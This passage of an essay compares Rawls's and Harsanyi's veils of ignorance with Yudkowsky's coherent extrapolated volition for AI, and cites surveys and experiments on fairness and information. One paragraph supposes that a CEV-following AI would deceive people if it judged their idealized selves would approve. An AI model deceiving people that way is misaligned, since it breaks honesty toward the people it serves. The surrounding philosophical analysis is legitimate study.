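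Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start from a random dictator. In the same note on Arbital, he wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. He added that humans of ordinary intelligence probably should not attempt it, even with a long time to think. He did not withdraw CEV as an ideal, but his doubt weakens the argument that programmers need only make the first procedure good enough, because they might not notice if it wasn't.

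### Recent arguments about where people would end up

Some recent work on AI starts from different assumptions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal which AI must help it discover. *Positive Alignment* aims to support human flourishing throughout the development of AI, without assuming that flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint. CEV can work despite a good deal of disagreement, because the AI would leave the disputed questions open. But if people agreed only about paperclips, CEV would give very little guidance about what else to do with a superintelligence.

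In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, Habryka considers what would happen if an AI extrapolated only one person, possibly a bad one. He argues that most people, including dictators, would end up wanting a world full of happy and interesting lives. He says dictators do many terrible things to stay in power and would not need to if their position were secure. He does not claim that all minds would converge, and he still thinks it is important to include many people in the process.

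One reply to Habryka concerns a religious zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. If he wants this only because he thinks God does, he might stop wanting it when he learned that there was no God. But by then he might want it for its own sake, as part of his picture of a just world, and would go on wanting it. Habryka responds that such commitments are rare among people whose minds are intact. Nobody in this exchange has tested what people would want after extrapolation, so the two sides are relying on different guesses about human nature.

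*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a response from May 2026, argues that the result may depend on whether a person first gains knowledge or the power to change themselves. If Hitler first learned economics and psychology, he might realize that he had blamed Jews for things they did not cause and give up his hatred. If he first gained control over his own mind, he might make his hatred permanent before he learned anything, for fear that learning would change his values.

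A commenter replies that CEV already allows for this. The AI would consider both orders, treat the difference as spread, and act only on what the results have in common. This is faithful to the 2004 essay, and it prevents the programmers from settling Hitler's values by choosing an order. But the commenter admits that this leaves open how much weight each order should get. If the many possible orders all counted equally, a few strange ones might cast doubt on almost any wish.

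*Position* proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish could override. It compares this minimum to Rawls's primary goods, since almost any set of aims needs these things to succeed. It describes CEV, by contrast, as "volitional all the way down", because the only test of a correct answer is what humanity would want. An AI running CEV would deceive people if it concluded that their idealized selves would approve of a kindly deception.

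*Position* points out that CEV already depends on accuracy and competence, because an AI cannot work out what people would want if they knew more unless it gets the facts right. Honesty and lawfulness are different, since someone has to decide in advance that they matter more than anything people might come to want. Yudkowsky did not trust programmers to make that kind of decision. A rule against lying seems much safer than a rule in favour of glorious death, but the safety of a rule requiring lawfulness depends on the laws, which in the America of 1800 included some that protected slavery.

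## Which biases each operation removes and which it leaves

A slaveholder in America in 1800 could misjudge slavery for several reasons at once. He profited from it, he sided with other slaveholders, and he may have believed that the people he owned did not mind it much. Hiding from him that he was an owner would remove the influence of profit on his judgment, and telling him the truth would correct his belief. Some other biases, such as self-deception, involve both partiality and error.

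The table shows what each device does about nine biases. The entries for the two veils cover only the effect of hiding information, not of the general knowledge and good reasoning that Rawls and Harsanyi also give their choosers.

| Bias | Thick veil | Thin veil | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Removes it | Removes it | Leaves it, unless the person wishes to be less selfish |
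| Group loyalty | Removes it, except towards groups that all the parties share | Removes the chooser's own, but counts everyone's among their desires | Removes loyalty that rests on mistakes |
| Bargaining power | Removes it | Removes it | Leaves it, unless the rule for combining wishes removes it |
| Attachment to a religion or ideal | Hides it | Hides the chooser's own, but counts everyone's | Tests it against facts and arguments |
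| Attitude to risk | Hides it | Hides the chooser's own, but everyone's affects their utilities | Corrects only mistakes about the odds |
| False factual belief | Leaves it | Leaves it | Corrects it |
| Poor reasoning | Leaves it | Leaves it | Corrects it |
| Self-deception | Removes the motive, but not beliefs it has already produced | Removes the motive, but not beliefs it has already produced | Exposes it |
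| Errors shared by a whole culture | Hides current desires, but leaves shared false beliefs | Leaves both | Corrects those that rest on bad facts or arguments |

### Loyalty, faith and self-deception

Group loyalty is harder to remove than self-interest. Rawls's parties cannot favour their own race, class or religion, but they know they all belong to one society, so the veil does not stop them from favouring it over foreigners.

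Harsanyi's chooser forgets their own loyalties but takes on other people's when imagining their lives. Suppose 90 people in a town belong to one church and 10 to another, and everyone wants their own church to have the better building. The chooser has a 90% chance of being someone who wants the larger congregation to have it. A rule against malicious preferences would not exclude these preferences, because none of these people wishes anyone harm.

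Extrapolation would weaken a loyalty that depends on a factual mistake, such as a belief that members of other churches are dishonest. But a father who cares more about his own children than about other people's is not making such a mistake, and he may feel the same way after learning a lot about the other children.

Rawls's veil hides a person's religion, so the devout woman could not appeal to her faith behind it. Under extrapolation she could, but she would have to accept that she might lose her faith as she learned more. Yudkowsky thinks that people with opposed beliefs might all accept this risk. He imagines al-Qaeda members who are building a superintelligent AI and are afraid of making a mistake. They ask what they would advise an atheistic American Jew to do in their place. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless because he would refuse. They need advice that would help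 even someone who is badly wrong, so they might tell him to extrapolate what he and the rest of the world would want if they knew more and thought better. They should then follow the same advice themselves.

Both sides can agree to extrapolated volition while expecting to win, since the terrorists think everyone would eventually see the truth of Islam. Yudkowsky would warn them not to check whether humanity had become Muslim.

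More knowledge does not take away anyone's bargaining power. Braithwaite's trumpeter would keep his advantage however much both musicians knew. CEV removes the advantages of money and office by counting everyone alive equally at the start. A reader commenting on Arbital objects that this greatly reduces the influence of researchers, investors and regulators. The reader argues that if the aim is to avoid conflict, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to work against the project. That would make influence depend on bargaining power again. Counting everyone equally is a decision about fairness that the programmers have to make before they extrapolate anyone's volition.

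The veil of ignorance can leave self-deception in place. A rich man may sincerely believe that low taxes help the poor, and believe it because it suits him. If he tries to reason as though he did not know his income, he will still have the belief and will probably treat it as a general fact about economics. Overconfidence could cause a similar problem. Baumann and Liu (2026), in *Overconfidence behind the veil of ignorance*, registered an experiment in which people estimate their chances of reaching the top of an income distribution and then decide how to allocate income. Someone who feels sure of reaching the top has little reason to protect the people at the bottom. Extrapolation would do better here if it could examine a person's motives, as it does when it finds the hatred behind Fred's plan to kill Steve.

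Attitude to risk may not be a bias. If someone refuses to fly because they think one flight in a hundred crashes, extrapolation would correct that belief. But someone who knows the true rate and still prefers the train has not made a mistake, and is not favouring anyone unfairly.

### An informed egoist

Some slaveholders might free their slaves if they understood what slavery was like. Others already understand a good deal. A slaveholder who threatens to sell people away from their children knows how much they fear it, since that fear is why the threat works. Learning more psychology might only make him better at making threats.

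A slaveholder may want to be rich and comfortable, know how slavery makes him so, and not care what it does to anyone else. He makes no factual mistake that extrapolation could correct. A full-information theory might imply that slavery was bad for him in some way he had missed, for example because he would enjoy honest friendships more than obedience. But this depends on what he happens to enjoy, and it gives him no reason to care about the slaves for their own sake.

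One reply is that the slaveholder does not have all the facts until he has imagined them vividly, as in Sidgwick's emotional forecast, but that forecast covers only what his choices would be like for him. If we also required him to feel the slaves' fear, he might be unable to continue holding slaves. If he could feel it and remain indifferent, the extra information would not have removed his bias. If we made sure that it moved him, we would be giving him compassion, and so changing his character as well as adding to his knowledge.

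Better reasoning may not make him impartial either. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* describes five studies of how self-interest distorts people's judgments of others' character. Education meant to encourage impartiality reduced the bias in one study but not in a later one. Making people feel accountable for their judgments had no consistent effect. A short lesson is much weaker than extrapolation, so these results do not show what years of reflection would do.

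One of CEV's two better answers is that it includes people's wish to be better than they are, which would help if the slaveholder was ashamed of himself. Yudkowsky guesses that most people have some wish of this kind, though he calls his reasoning on this point "worthless" because it rests only on intuition.

CEV also extrapolates the slaves' wishes. Their wish to be free would be strong and clear, so it could block the slaveholder's wish to keep them even if he never changed his mind. This protects them only because CEV counts their wishes, so it would not protect a being whom the procedure left out.

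The veil of ignorance protects slaves because a slaveholder behind it might turn out to be one of them. It doesn't make him any kinder, and his character would be the same once he learned that he was an owner.

### A misinformed impartial chooser

Suppose someone wants to be fair to everybody but believes that slaves feel very little pain. She imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in a society of ten people, one of whom is a slave. Slavery raises each free person's utility by 1 and lowers the slave's by 20, but she thinks it lowers the slave's by only 5. She calculates an average gain of (9 − 5) / 10 = 0.4, so she chooses slavery even though she has given every person equal weight. Slavery actually changes average utility by (9 − 20) / 10 = −1.1.

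Someone behind the veil of ignorance who mistakenly believes that being a slave would not hurt much will still believe it when she does not know whether she is the slave. Hiding more from her would not correct the mistake.

Parts of Rawls's theory other than the veil partly protect against this error. Under maximin, it does not matter if a party underestimates the slave's loss, as long as she still recognizes that the slave is worst off. And because liberty is one of Rawls's primary goods, she can see that slaves are badly off even if she is wrong about how they feel.

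That defence fails if the mistake is about who counts. A chooser who thinks some group cannot suffer may leave its members out. In Harsanyi's formula, this changes n, the number of people she might turn out to be. For Rawls, it affects whose position can count as the worst. Suppose people create artificial beings that can suffer, but everyone believes they cannot. The choosers would all agree to let people treat these beings as tools, and none would notice a conflict of interest, because none would imagine being one of them.

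Rawls and Harsanyi could reply that their choosers know the relevant general facts, including which beings can suffer. This would solve the problem for an ideal chooser, but only by adding knowledge, which a veil does not do. A real person using the veil has to rely on their own beliefs. If their whole culture shares a false belief about which beings can suffer, asking other people in it to use the veil too would not reveal the error.

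Extrapolation is meant to correct errors like this one. Arbital uses this to explain why CEV should extrapolate humans but not other mammals. If people ought to care about mammals and would realize this after more thought, their extrapolated selves will protect mammals. If the programmers gave mammals a vote from the start, they might be making an irreversible mistake. Arbital also points out that extrapolated animals might want strange things, and could outvote humans to choose a world in which they ruled over other suffering animals.

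But adding knowledge protects mammals only if people would care about them once they knew the facts. People could learn exactly how much pigs suffer and still decide that eating pork justifies the suffering.

### If most people are selfish

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay discusses a version of this problem, asking what would happen if only 20% of people were nice, or would become nice when extrapolated. The low number might be hard to notice, because even 20% could supply all the famous examples of kindness that people like to repeat.

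The other 80% are selfish, so they would not vote for a world that is terrible for themselves. But they might adopt a rule that people can do anything they like with their computing power, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The rule would not harm the voters, except by distressing the 20% who care about fairness. The majority might also exclude the 20% from later decisions or make sure they grew up selfish too.

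Yudkowsky admitted that CEV did not rule this out, but he refused to add a safeguard against it. He thought any addition would make the procedure more complicated and more prone to mistakes, and might forbid something better than the programmers could understand. He also thought that if the programmers adjusted CEV until they liked the result, they might as well give up on asking humanity. He added that they might even spoil a good outcome, because people could turn out much kinder after extrapolation than anyone had feared.

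He also had an answer for people who think everyone else is rotten. To judge that humanity is bad, they must have something better in mind, and CEV would draw on the part of them that makes this judgment. This is reassuring if most people would be horrified by the torture, but in the 80/20 case most would not be.

In a question-and-answer section, Christian Rovner told Yudkowsky that the case made him uncomfortable. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner was thinking of certain rights as inalienable, whatever the majority wanted. He argued that an AI can learn of such rights only by asking people who believe in them, and that if most extrapolated people did not believe in a right, a programmer who wrote it in anyway would be taking over the world. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of inalienable rights to have power over him if he did not share it. Rovner answered that he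 wanted each minority to have that power only over itself.

Yudkowsky's reply is convincing when people disagree about how to run their own lives, but it is much weaker here because the tortured beings do not exist when the vote takes place. Someone who lets existing people decide has already chosen to give the victims no say. Programmers might also write a bad list of rights, but that is a reason to keep the list short, and a rule against torture is an obvious candidate for it.

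Yudkowsky allowed programmers to stop. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. They could refuse to build an AI that followed CEV, hold a vote to shut it down before it took control, or leave that decision to the Last Judge. After stopping, they could try extrapolating someone else's volition, such as that of an idealized human with a push towards altruism or an imaginary civilization of exceptionally nice people. They would then use their own idea of niceness to decide whose wishes counted, though he thought even this might be better than letting humanity die out.

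### The contributors' check

Arbital gives a later version under the heading "Selfish bastards", in which 90% of people, when extrapolated, would accept a world where owning artificial people was legal, as long as they themselves were owners. The other 10% include everyone paying for or building the AI.

The article argues that the usual reasons for sharing power would not apply. The builders want to be fair to the 90%, but they also want to be fair to the artificial people. They would not lose the majority's support, because they never had it. They cannot assume the majority is wiser, because they and the majority would still disagree after every improvement in knowledge and reasoning. A determined minority could not block the result, because the owners would gain so much from it.

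Arbital's solution has three stages.

1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive and works out what they would choose together.
2. It then extrapolates only the people who contributed to the project and gives them more or less weight depending on their contribution. They can accept or reject the first result, but they cannot change it. If they accept it, the AI carries it out.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out the parts of people's extrapolated minds that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on the new result, and if they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

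The AI also tries to prevent tactical voting. When it extrapolates everyone in the first stage, it removes their concern about the coming check. When contributors vote, they have to decide whether the result is too horrible to allow, without considering whether they would prefer the next result.

The contributors' vote mainly moves partiality from one group to another. It helps if the contributors are kinder than most people, as they are in Arbital's example, but paying for an AI doesn't make a person kind. If the contributors are as selfish as everyone else, they will approve of slavery in the second stage, and the AI will never reach the third.

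The weighting could make this worse. Arbital suggests several measures of contribution, including how much someone did and how much they did compared with what they could have done. Suppose a billionaire gives a tenth of his fortune and supplies 60% of the money, while a nurse gives half of her savings. The first measure could let the billionaire decide the vote alone, whereas the second would give the nurse more weight than him. The check would therefore bring back bargaining power, to a degree that depends on the measure.

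The check still has two useful limits. Contributors can only vote yes or no, so a selfish one cannot use the vote to propose a future that favours him. They also vote as their extrapolated selves, so they should not reject a good future just because it looks strange to them now. But they still know who they are, and their vote has no rule like the one Yudkowsky applies to outsiders who advise him on what an AI should do. He says he would delete their names from the advice before reading it, so that Dennis, who thinks he should own the world, could not ask to own it.

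The third stage removes some partiality because it excludes wishes that would ignore other people. Arbital defends this as poetic justice, since someone who would happily act alone against everyone else cannot fairly complain if others do the same to them. But the filter might miss the wishes that caused the problem. A man could sincerely want to consult every living human and still see nothing wrong with owning artificial people. The filter would remove his wish only if artificial people counted as "others", and the programmers would have to decide that in advance.

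A veil would deal with selfish voters more directly. If they all had to consider that they might be one of the artificial people, most of them would vote against slavery without becoming any kinder. The veil would work only if someone had already decided to include artificial people among those the voters might turn out to be.

### An experiment with a veil

Nobody can forget as much as Rawls's parties do or learn as much as Yudkowsky's extrapolated selves would. But researchers have tested how people choose when they don't know one fact about themselves, or when they learn a few facts about society.

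Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Participants played a game in which they harvested trees for a bonus. Each belonged to a group of four whose fields ranged from poor to rich, though the other three players were really computer programs. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would help the worst-off players or add as many trees as possible to the group's harvest, which meant helping those with richer fields. Some chose before they knew which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

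People who did not know their field were more likely to help the worst-off. Their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high in a study of 890 people, and 2.2 times as high in a study of 891 people who played the game in real time. But there was no significant effect in a study of 235 people where the options were called only "Principle A" and "Principle B". Participants may have needed a description in words to think about fairness.

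The researchers then gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. They looked closely at people who had benefited from their first choice but would lose by repeating it. In the study of 890 people, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off stuck with that choice, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their field. Among people who had first chosen the largest harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%, so the veil did not make people more likely to stick with whatever they had chosen.

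These figures overstate how far the veil changed people. Many of those who knew they had a poor field had probably chosen to help the worst-off because it benefited them, so it is not surprising that they switched when it no longer did. Some people behind the veil must have chosen the same principle because they thought it was fair. The extra round was also hypothetical, so people lost nothing by sticking to a principle. Even so, about a third of the veil group gave up helping the worst-off when they imagined having a better field.

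Participants knew their own aims and attitudes to risk, so this was much closer to Harsanyi's veil than to Rawls's. Most still preferred to help the worst-off, as Rawls would have hoped. Weidinger and colleagues do not think caution alone explains this. By their measure, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices in the first study, and attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. But people wrote the explanations after choosing, and some may have called their choice fair because it sounded better than saying they had played it safe.

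Other experiments give conflicting evidence about the motive. *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* reports that participants' views on redistribution became more extreme as they grew more certain of their incomes. It concludes that most people were insuring themselves against bad luck and only some cared about equality. In *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025), participants made two kinds of choice that carried the same risk for them, but only one kind affected other people's wealth. Their concern for equality was unrelated to their attitude to risk. Rawls's parties can be self-interested, but the motive matters after the veil is lifted, because someone who wanted only insurance no longer needs it.

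### Experiments with facts

*How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues, 2015) describes an online survey of roughly 4,000 Americans, about half of whom received information about inequality. These respondents could look up their place in the income distribution and see what they would have earned if everyone had shared equally in economic growth since 1980. They also saw that the economy had grown faster when top tax rates were high, and that only the largest 0.1% of estates pay estate tax.

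The information changed how people felt about inequality much more than it changed the policies they wanted.

| Opinion | Without the information | Change with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10 points |
| Taxes on millionaires should rise | 74% | +5 points |
| The minimum wage should rise | 69% | +3 points |
| Preferred average tax rate for the richest 1% | 30.2% | +0.9 points |
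| The estate tax should rise | 17% | +36 points |

The estate tax is the exception, and the effect was almost as large a month later. Many people had thought the tax affected far more families than it does, so the correction changed their understanding of the policy. Similarly, Fred asks for a different box once he knows where the diamond is. The other facts made inequality look worse without showing that a particular policy would help. Kuziemko and colleagues also found that the information lowered trust in government, which may have made people less willing to let it solve the problem.

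The researchers chose facts that they thought would increase support for redistribution, so the survey was not a neutral test of what informed people want. The comparison of tax rates and growth did not show that one caused the other. In the group that received the information, 20% of people dropped out, compared with 9% in the other group, though those who remained in the two groups were broadly similar. An extrapolation would have to include the facts on the other side, and nobody can tell from this survey what people would want after learning those too.

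Later research also finds that facts often make little difference to policy views. *(Mis-)Perceptions, information, and political polarization* (Marino, Iacono and Mollerstrom, 2024) reviewed 59 studies in which people received accurate information on subjects such as inequality and social mobility. Of 185 results in that review, 63% showed no significant effect on support for redistribution, 23% an increase and 14% a decrease, according to *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?* (Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues, 2026). *Lifting the Veil of Ignorance* (Stumpf and Uebelmesser, 2026) found no significant average effect from giving Germans information about wealth.

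CEV also depends on whether better information brings people closer together. In a survey that Marino and colleagues ran alongside their review, Americans of all political leanings expected that it would. The review found that information often drives groups further apart, because they react to it in ways that strengthen what they already wanted. But Blesse and colleagues report no effect on polarization in 78% of cases, an increase in 12% and a decrease in 10%. *How do people of different political leanings respond to information* describes a study in which information did bring groups closer, because far-right respondents became much more supportive of redistribution after learning about wage gaps in their countries.

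A Swiss experiment helps explain why an average can hide so much. In *Beliefs about Inequality and the Nature of Support for Redistribution*, Henkel, Fehr and colleagues (2024) had 1,031 people divide money between themselves and a stranger in 12 different situations. About 47% mostly tried to make the amounts equal, 38% gave up money to help strangers who had less but would not pay to reduce what richer ones got, and 15% mostly kept as much as they could. Six months later, the researchers asked the same people what share of Swiss income went to the top 1%. The average guess was 54%, while the true figure is 12%, and the selfish participants were about as wrong as everyone else.

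The researchers told half of the participants the true figure, then let everyone donate up to 20 francs to campaigns for or against a higher tax on the capital income of the rich. Most of those who heard the figure remembered it at the end, whether they were selfish, altruistic or inequality-averse. But only inequality-averse participants with above-median incomes became less willing to support the tax. Hearing the figure made little difference to what the selfish and altruistic participants gave.

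The selfish participants therefore had the same mistaken belief as the others and corrected it just as well, but the belief had little to do with what they wanted. There were only about 160 of them, so the study could have missed a small effect. They also learned that inequality was lower than they had thought, which gave them no new reason to be generous. Henkel and colleagues did not test how these participants would respond to learning that other people were worse off than they had thought.

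## Theories that remove some knowledge and add other knowledge

A veil of ignorance leaves false beliefs in place, and extrapolation can leave people selfish, so it makes sense to remove some knowledge and add other knowledge. The main authors in this debate do both, but they differ in what they use each for.

### Planning a life with full information

Rawls hides facts from people choosing principles of justice, but he supplies all the relevant facts when he asks what is good for a single person. In section 64 of *A Theory of Justice*, he adopts Sidgwick's idea of a perfect forecast and calls his version deliberative rationality. On this view, a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose if they reviewed all those facts, worked out what carrying out each plan would be like, made no errors of reasoning, and were not confused about what they wanted.

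Real people rarely know enough to find that plan. A printer might spend years learning to set metal type just before computers take over the work. If the printer did the best he could with the information he had, Rawls would call his plan subjectively rational and would not blame him for how it turned out. A person can also stop deliberating before finding the best plan, once a better one would no longer be worth the extra thought.

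Following Brandt, Rawls suggests that people should look at where their desires came from, but he would keep a desire with an unfortunate history if it fitted well into a rational plan.

Deliberative rationality also includes a kind of impartiality. A person may care less about a distant pleasure because it is less likely to happen, but not merely because it is distant. At every age, they should be able to endorse what they did earlier, as if their younger and older selves had claims on each other. Rawls notes that this resembles a principle of justice, but he treats it as part of being rational and does not derive it by hiding the chooser's age.

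### Why only justice needs a veil

In section 68, Rawls says that a veil of ignorance restricts many judgments about justice, but that judgments about a person's good "may rely upon a full knowledge of the facts".

A woman deciding whether to become a nurse or a violinist should consider her talent, her savings and what she enjoys. Her friends may think she is making a mistake, but she can ignore their advice. She and her neighbours have to live under the same tax law, though, so they need principles that all of them accept. Rawls also thinks it is good for people to have different plans, because nobody can develop every talent and we enjoy what other people do with theirs, but he sees no such benefit in disagreement about justice.

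The woman can safely use everything she knows about herself because the principles of justice are already fixed. If she is rich, she may plan around her wealth, but she cannot use it to change the rules about what the rich owe. Rawls therefore needs people to choose the principles before they learn who they are.

### Returning knowledge in stages

People also need to know a lot about their society before they can write its laws. In section 31, Rawls describes a four-stage sequence, suggested by the history of the United States Constitution, in which people gradually get their knowledge back.

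| Stage | What people decide | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | Principles of justice | General facts, and that their society is in the circumstances of justice |
| Constitutional convention | The powers of government and citizens' basic rights | Also their society's resources, wealth and political culture |
| Legislature | Laws and economic policies | The full range of general facts about their society and economy, but nothing about themselves |
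| Courts, officials and citizens | How the rules apply to particular cases | Everything |

Suppose a country has one large church and several small ones, and its politicians win votes by attacking the small ones. Delegates to the convention would know this but not which church they belonged to. They could see the need to protect religious minorities from elected majorities, and they could not write the constitution to suit their own church.

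Legislators can then use economic facts to work out which policies would most help the worst-off. They would learn the class sizes that Buchak wanted to show the parties, but only after the principles had been chosen. Rawls says that even with these facts, often the most we can say for an economic policy is that it is not clearly unjust. If several laws would satisfy the principles, a legislature acting under a just constitution may enact any of them.

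At each stage, people get the information they need to apply the principles intelligently, but not information that would bias them or set them against one another. Rawls lifts the last restrictions for judges and officials because by then a full system of rules is in place. This works best when the rules leave little to decide, since a judge with a lot of discretion could still be lenient with a defendant from their own church. Rawls takes the principles for deciding when citizens may disobey an unjust law from the original position, not from this last stage.

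In section 72, Rawls also says that a just society should be part of an ideal that rational people could desire above everything else "once they had full knowledge and experience of what it was". Otherwise, he says, wanting to act justly would be like preferring tea to coffee.

This brings back informed desire as a check on the principles. The check is fairly weak, because people often learn to want what their society offers, but Rawls applies it only to principles that the parties have already chosen behind the veil.

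### True preferences and equal chances

In his 1977 essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi combines the operations differently. He keeps the chooser who has an equal chance of being anyone, but corrects the preferences that go into the calculation.

A person's manifest preferences are the ones their behaviour shows, and they may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or a passing emotion. Their true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi thinks a person's own preferences must be the final test of what is good for them, so if we say that someone wants something bad for them, we must mean that it conflicts with what they want at some deeper level.

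An example shows why he needs both parts. Five villagers have to decide whether to replace an old well. Four of them like the water and don't know that it contains arsenic. Each of them gives keeping the well a utility of 6 and replacing it 4. The fifth owns the well and sells the water but never drinks it. He knows about the arsenic and gives keeping the well 9 and replacing it 3.

Equal chances alone lead to the wrong choice. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five villagers, using their manifest preferences, expects (4 × 6 + 9) / 5 = 6.6 from the old well and (4 × 4 + 3) / 5 = 3.8 from a new one, and so would keep the old well. Information alone does not change the owner's mind, because he already knows about the arsenic. If the other four learn about it and lower their utility for the old well to 1, the chooser expects (4 × 1 + 9) / 5 = 2.6 from keeping it and would replace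 it.

Harsanyi then leaves out some preferences altogether, even true ones. His examples are sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that our duties to other people come from goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help them hurt another. He still counts a sadist as a member of the moral community, but excludes the part of their personality that wants to hurt people.

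Harsanyi's rule of excluding antisocial preferences neither removes any of the chooser's knowledge nor adds to it. Yudkowsky would discount Fred's hatred of Steve because Fred wishes to be free of hatred, whereas Harsanyi would ignore it even if Fred were proud of it. Harsanyi therefore has to judge which preferences are antisocial, and he doesn't have a full theory of this. In a footnote, he says that a satisfactory account of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward for utilitarian philosophy.

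Rawls describes a society in which most people abhor certain religious or sexual practices, and even the thought of others doing these things in private makes them angry. Suppose a ban would raise the utility of 90 people by 1 each and lower that of the other 10 by 8 each. The total gain of 90 exceeds the total loss of 80, so adding up utilities favors the ban. Better information might not change this result, because Rawls sees no sure way to rule out such feelings as irrational. Harsanyi could call them antisocial, but some of the 90 may feel disgust without any malice.

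Rawls gives the feelings of the 90 no weight if they have no basis in the principles of justice. The parties chose equal liberty before they knew what most people in their society would find disgusting. Rawls describes the principles as an agreement "not to take into account certain feelings" when people judge one another's conduct.

### Judges who know who everyone is

Harsanyi remarks that his chooser could just as well be an interested outsider. His theory would then be a modern version of Adam Smith's theory of the impartial and sympathetic observer. Equal chances of being in anyone's position would make the observer impartial, and imagining other people's lives with those people's tastes would make the observer sympathetic.

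Smith's observer is an early example of an ideal observer, an imagined judge who knows all the relevant facts and is impartial. The best-known modern account is Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951), which holds that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. A summary from the Swiss university EPFL lists six characteristics: the observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives everything, has no personal stake, is free of passion, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. The facts have to be nonmoral because it would be circular to explain why slavery is wrong by appealing to a judge defined as already knowing that it is.

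Firth makes the judge impartial without a veil, by removing the motive for favouring anyone. Rawls and Harsanyi instead remove the knowledge that a partial person would use. Firth's observer knows which musician is Matthew and which is Luke, and how much each man minds the noise. But Rawls notes that the observer has only general interests, not particular ones. The observer might care about people enjoying their evenings, for example, but not about Matthew getting more enjoyable evenings than Luke.

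In section 30, Rawls says that this definition does not conflict with his own theory, because an ideal observer might approve of exactly those societies that satisfy the theory's two principles. He objects that we cannot work out from the definition what the observer would approve of, because it specifies so little about the observer's interests.

One way to fill this gap is to make the observer perfectly sympathetic. The observer imagines being each person in turn, feels their pleasures and pains, and approves of a society in proportion to the total. In society A, whose members have utilities of 2, 9 and 13, the observer would feel a total of 24, while Harsanyi's chooser would expect the average, 8. The two methods rank societies of the same size the same way, but can rank societies of different sizes differently. Adding a fourth person with a utility of 4 would raise the total to 28 but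 lower the average to 7.

Rawls objects that the sympathetic observer treats many people as if they were one. He quotes the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, who asks why it would make sense for me to suffer at the dentist's to avoid a toothache but not to hurt Jones to save Robinson from an equal one. For Rawls, the difference is that I benefit from my own visit to the dentist, while Jones gets nothing. He says utilitarianism "mistakes impersonality for impartiality", and that an impartial judge should instead apply principles the people in dispute would have chosen for themselves in a fair position.

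Full sympathy also does not tell the observer what to do when people's interests conflict. A mother with one concert ticket and two children she loves equally cannot decide who should have it by loving them more. Rawls considers Nagel's idea of someone who chooses principles knowing that they will split into all the members of society, living every life as separate people with separate memories. He admits it is unclear what they would choose, though he thinks his own principles now look more attractive than maximizing total happiness. If he is right, someone can know about everyone and care about them equally without adding up their pleasures and pains.

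Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that Adam Smith never made the mistake Rawls describes. Smith's spectator compares people's interests as each person sees them, without merging them into one set of desires. Ben-Moshe is more critical of Firth, who wrote that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". It is hard to know how such a being would react, or why we should care.

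Smith's spectator is more like an ordinary person. We learn to see ourselves through other people's eyes, but we notice that some of those people don't know the facts and others have something to gain. To correct for both error and partiality, we imagine a bystander who knows the facts and has nothing to gain. In a slaveholding society, however, people might imagine a bystander who considers only slaveholders' interests. Ben-Moshe adds a universal spectator, who considers everyone affected. That gives the right answer about slavery, but a slaveholder could accept the narrower spectator and see no need for the wider one.

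### Advice with the names removed

In coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), nobody forgets who they are. But Yudkowsky also has to explain why programmers should extrapolate everyone's volition, and not just their own and their friends'. To do this, he hides who gave the advice by deleting people's names from it before he reads it.

Suppose a selfish woman hears Dennis claim the world for himself. She might prefer to own it herself, but she cannot ask for that without using her name. The best advice she can give Yudkowsky is to ignore people who argue as Dennis does, so she recommends a general rule even though she is still selfish.

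Rawls has a similar requirement in section 23. People must be able to state principles of justice without proper names or "rigged definite descriptions", so a principle can't require everyone to serve Pericles, or to serve the man born in a certain house on a certain day. Rawls admits that it is hard to say exactly which descriptions are rigged. He can leave this problem unsolved because his parties don't know which descriptions fit them.

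Yudkowsky's advisers know their own circumstances. In the reader's list of alternatives on Arbital, Carol, who is rich, proposes weighting people by their current influence, and Evelyn, who has many children, proposes counting future generations. Neither proposal contains a name, but each suits the person who makes it.

Yudkowsky's other test would catch some of these. He asks what advice he would give to programmers whose values he abhors, such as the al-Qaeda members in his example, and then follows it himself. Neither side would agree to count only the other, so the advice is to count everyone. Carol might give up her proposal if she imagined recommending it to programmers in a country where her enemies had all the money.

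Like a thin veil, these tests stop people from asking for special treatment and leave them free to use everything they know about the world. But the advisers still know their own aims and can choose a rule they expect to serve those aims. The al-Qaeda members, for example, expect that counting everyone would favour Islam. Behind a thin veil, they would have to consider that they might be women living under the laws they want.

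Arbital leaves out the dead and animals partly because they cannot protest. A chooser behind the veil might be anyone, so they would have no reason to care who can protest. Arbital does include young children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI, since ignoring powerless people who are alive seems unkind. That is closer to what a chooser behind the veil would recommend.

The contributors' check described on Arbital is further from a veil, because the people who write the rule know that "everyone who contributed to the project" describes them, even though it names no one.

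### Whether the order matters

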